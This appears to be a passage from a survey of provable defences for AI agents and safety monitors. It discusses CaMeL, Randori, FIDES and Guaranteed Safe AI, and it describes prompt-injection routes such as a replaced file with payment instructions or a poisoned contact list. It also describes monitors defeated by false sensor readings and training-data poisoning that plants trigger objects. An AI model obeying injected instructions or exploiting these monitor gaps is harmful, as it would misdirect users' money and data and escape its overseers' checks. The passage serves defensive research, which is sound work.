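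Separating the two models stopped almost every attack even without policies. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. Turning on the policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half and prevented only a handful of successful attacks. The policies might be more useful against an attacker who adapts, who could focus on changing values that the program does use.

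Many banking tasks fail under a strict policy because the user wants the agent to act on untrusted content, for example by paying a bill. Randori lets its planning model mark some untrusted values as acceptable before it has seen any of them. This recovers some of the lost tasks but also makes some attacks possible. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues report that an attack of the same kind succeeded in the original evaluation of CaMeL, whose developers considered it outside their threat model.

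*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that two separate models cannot handle a task whose steps appear only in untrusted data. The planning model worked around this limit in two of the runs without policies. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, it wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The attacker could then control the agent's actions through text the planning model had never read.

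### A bound on prompts and a list of permitted actions

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits both inputs and actions. It runs on gateways, the small computers that connect household or industrial devices to the internet. During an attack, language models propose defences and an ordinary program chooses among them. The program accepts only defences from a fixed list of ten, such as blocking listed senders, dividing the network into segments or keeping a security log. It also rejects combinations that conflict or need more resources than the gateway has.

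They model prompt manipulation as a bounded change to S, the description of the situation that the language models receive:

S̃ = S + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ

They then state two results:

- Every defence that the program activates is on the list.
- If the best-scoring combination is the same with and without the manipulation, the program activates the same defences.

The first result holds however large δ is, because the program can only pick from the list. The second assumes that the manipulation leaves the best combination unchanged, which is the claim that would need proof. Neither result uses Δ, so both would still hold without the bound.

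A bound could be useful if small changes in S caused only small changes in the scores, and the best combination scored clearly higher than the others. But a language model draws up the shortlist, and even a slight change in its input might change the shortlist. S also includes the type of threat, and there is no obvious distance between "port scan" and "botnet".

The list prevents an attacker from making the gateway run an arbitrary command, but the gateway can still make a bad choice from the list, such as blocking a legitimate device. The resource check can also fail because it relies on reports of spare capacity, which the paper includes among the signals an attacker may distort. If only 10% of the processor is free but 60% is reported as free, a combination that needs 40% passes the check.

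The experiments replayed recorded attacks and gave the system the correct threat labels, so they did not test manipulated descriptions. The final checks rejected 496 of 500 plans in one workload and 995 of 1,000 in the other. For each rejected plan, the gateway was to use a simple fallback defence instead.

### What the labels assume

A guarantee about actions still needs a perturbation model, which must specify where an attacker can write but not what the attacker writes. The email guarantee assumes that the forger can put anything in the invoice but nothing in the user's request. This is similar to a limit on the number of false sensors, except that the designer specifies which channels may be false instead of how many.

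Suppose the user writes "email it to Dana" and the assistant looks up the address in a contact list. If the email program adds senders to that list automatically, a forger could have added their own address a week earlier by sending a message under the name Dana. If the designer has labelled the contact list as trusted, the policy will allow an email to the forger. *SPA* (2026) examines such delayed attacks and keeps the labels attached to information that an agent carries from one request to the next.

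Costa and colleagues' tests also depended on the labels. With policies on, they found no genuine successful attacks on FIDES in AgentDojo, but they had labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The designer of a real system has no list of the fields attackers will use. The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues dismissed as benign or misjudged. One reason they gave was that an attack had altered text without changing the agent's steps, which is also how the false £9,400 would reach Dana.

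Even correct labels can get lost while a program runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if the program changes it after checking a secret. An unchanged variable can also reveal the result of that check, so the program could send out a secret under a public label. They also found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string.

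To rule out such errors, they wrote Randori in a small programming language of their own. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that untrusted data cannot influence trusted values in this language unless the program explicitly allows it. The theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes. The developer still has to label the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

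Another computer-checked theorem, from Dongol (2026), *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also assumes limits on the attack's behaviour. It compares an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the other one wouldn't. Dongol proves that the agent is secure in this sense, whatever its plan, if it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted content. For finite runs, the theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It may therefore not cover an attacker who can influence when the model obeys.

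### Safety monitors that depend on sensors

Some physical limits require no observations. If a mechanical governor keeps a 20 kg robot below 0.2 m/s, its kinetic energy never exceeds 0.4 joules, regardless of its sensor readings, compared with 22.5 joules at 1.5 m/s. A robot limited to 0.2 m/s is rarely useful, so a designer may instead add a monitor that allows full speed when the path is clear.

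The monitor has to observe whether the path is clear. If it uses the same distance sensor as the planner, a mirror on the wall gives both the same false reading. A proof that the monitor stops every dangerous command holds whatever the planner does, but only while the sensor's errors stay within the monitor's perturbation model. Scarbro and Mangal's shield likewise depends on its intervals for the error rates.

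A monitor that predicts the results of actions can also start from a false picture of the world, even without an attacker. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path. They also warn that a planner and a checker that share data or internal representations can fail together.

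An attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. Liu and colleagues describe how someone could tamper with a predictive model's training data so that an ordinary-looking object later triggers a false prediction. The model could still pass normal tests, because the object would not appear in them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this approach to AI systems in general. It has three parts:

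- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it has any effect.

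Critics object that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to exclude certain bugs, but by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson adds that an opponent will look for whatever the model leaves out, so even a 1% chance that a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous sequence would not be reassuring if people were trying to misuse it. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach just moves the problem to the world model, and would prefer researchers to study the threats directly.

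Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. The calculation can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. This bound works for accidental errors, but not against an opponent who can keep recreating a situation the model gets wrong.

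Their other proposal works better against opponents. The world model can allow a set of behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. For example, the model might let pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. The proof then covers someone who steps in front of a car on purpose, but not someone on a scooter at 6 m/s.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, defends this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model does not have to be exact as long as every claim in it is true. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. If observations start to contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a more cautious controller. This helps with many modelling errors, but a stealthy attack keeps the observations consistent with the model, so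 the monitor may never switch.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, writes in a comment on Ammann's reply, "For security, we need a model of the adversary." If attackers can use only the designed digital channels, proofs about the software are enough. Protecting against physical attacks also requires a model of the device and a proof against a stated class of attackers, which Omohundro says goes beyond today's common practice. In a comment on Dickson's article, he says the aim is to design systems that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break". The programme's guarantees therefore do not cover attackers that its models leave out.

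The remaining disagreement is whether a model can be broad enough to include realistic opponents and still allow a useful proof. A critic who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape calls the claim that it can "risible" in another comment on Ammann's reply, and adds that nobody who truly had a guarantee would need a monitor. Ammann considers the approach promising for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Omohundro suggests having a safety board decide which DNA sequences are safe and checking orders against its approved list. The proof would then only have to show that nobody can make the synthesis machine produce a sequence that isn't on the list.
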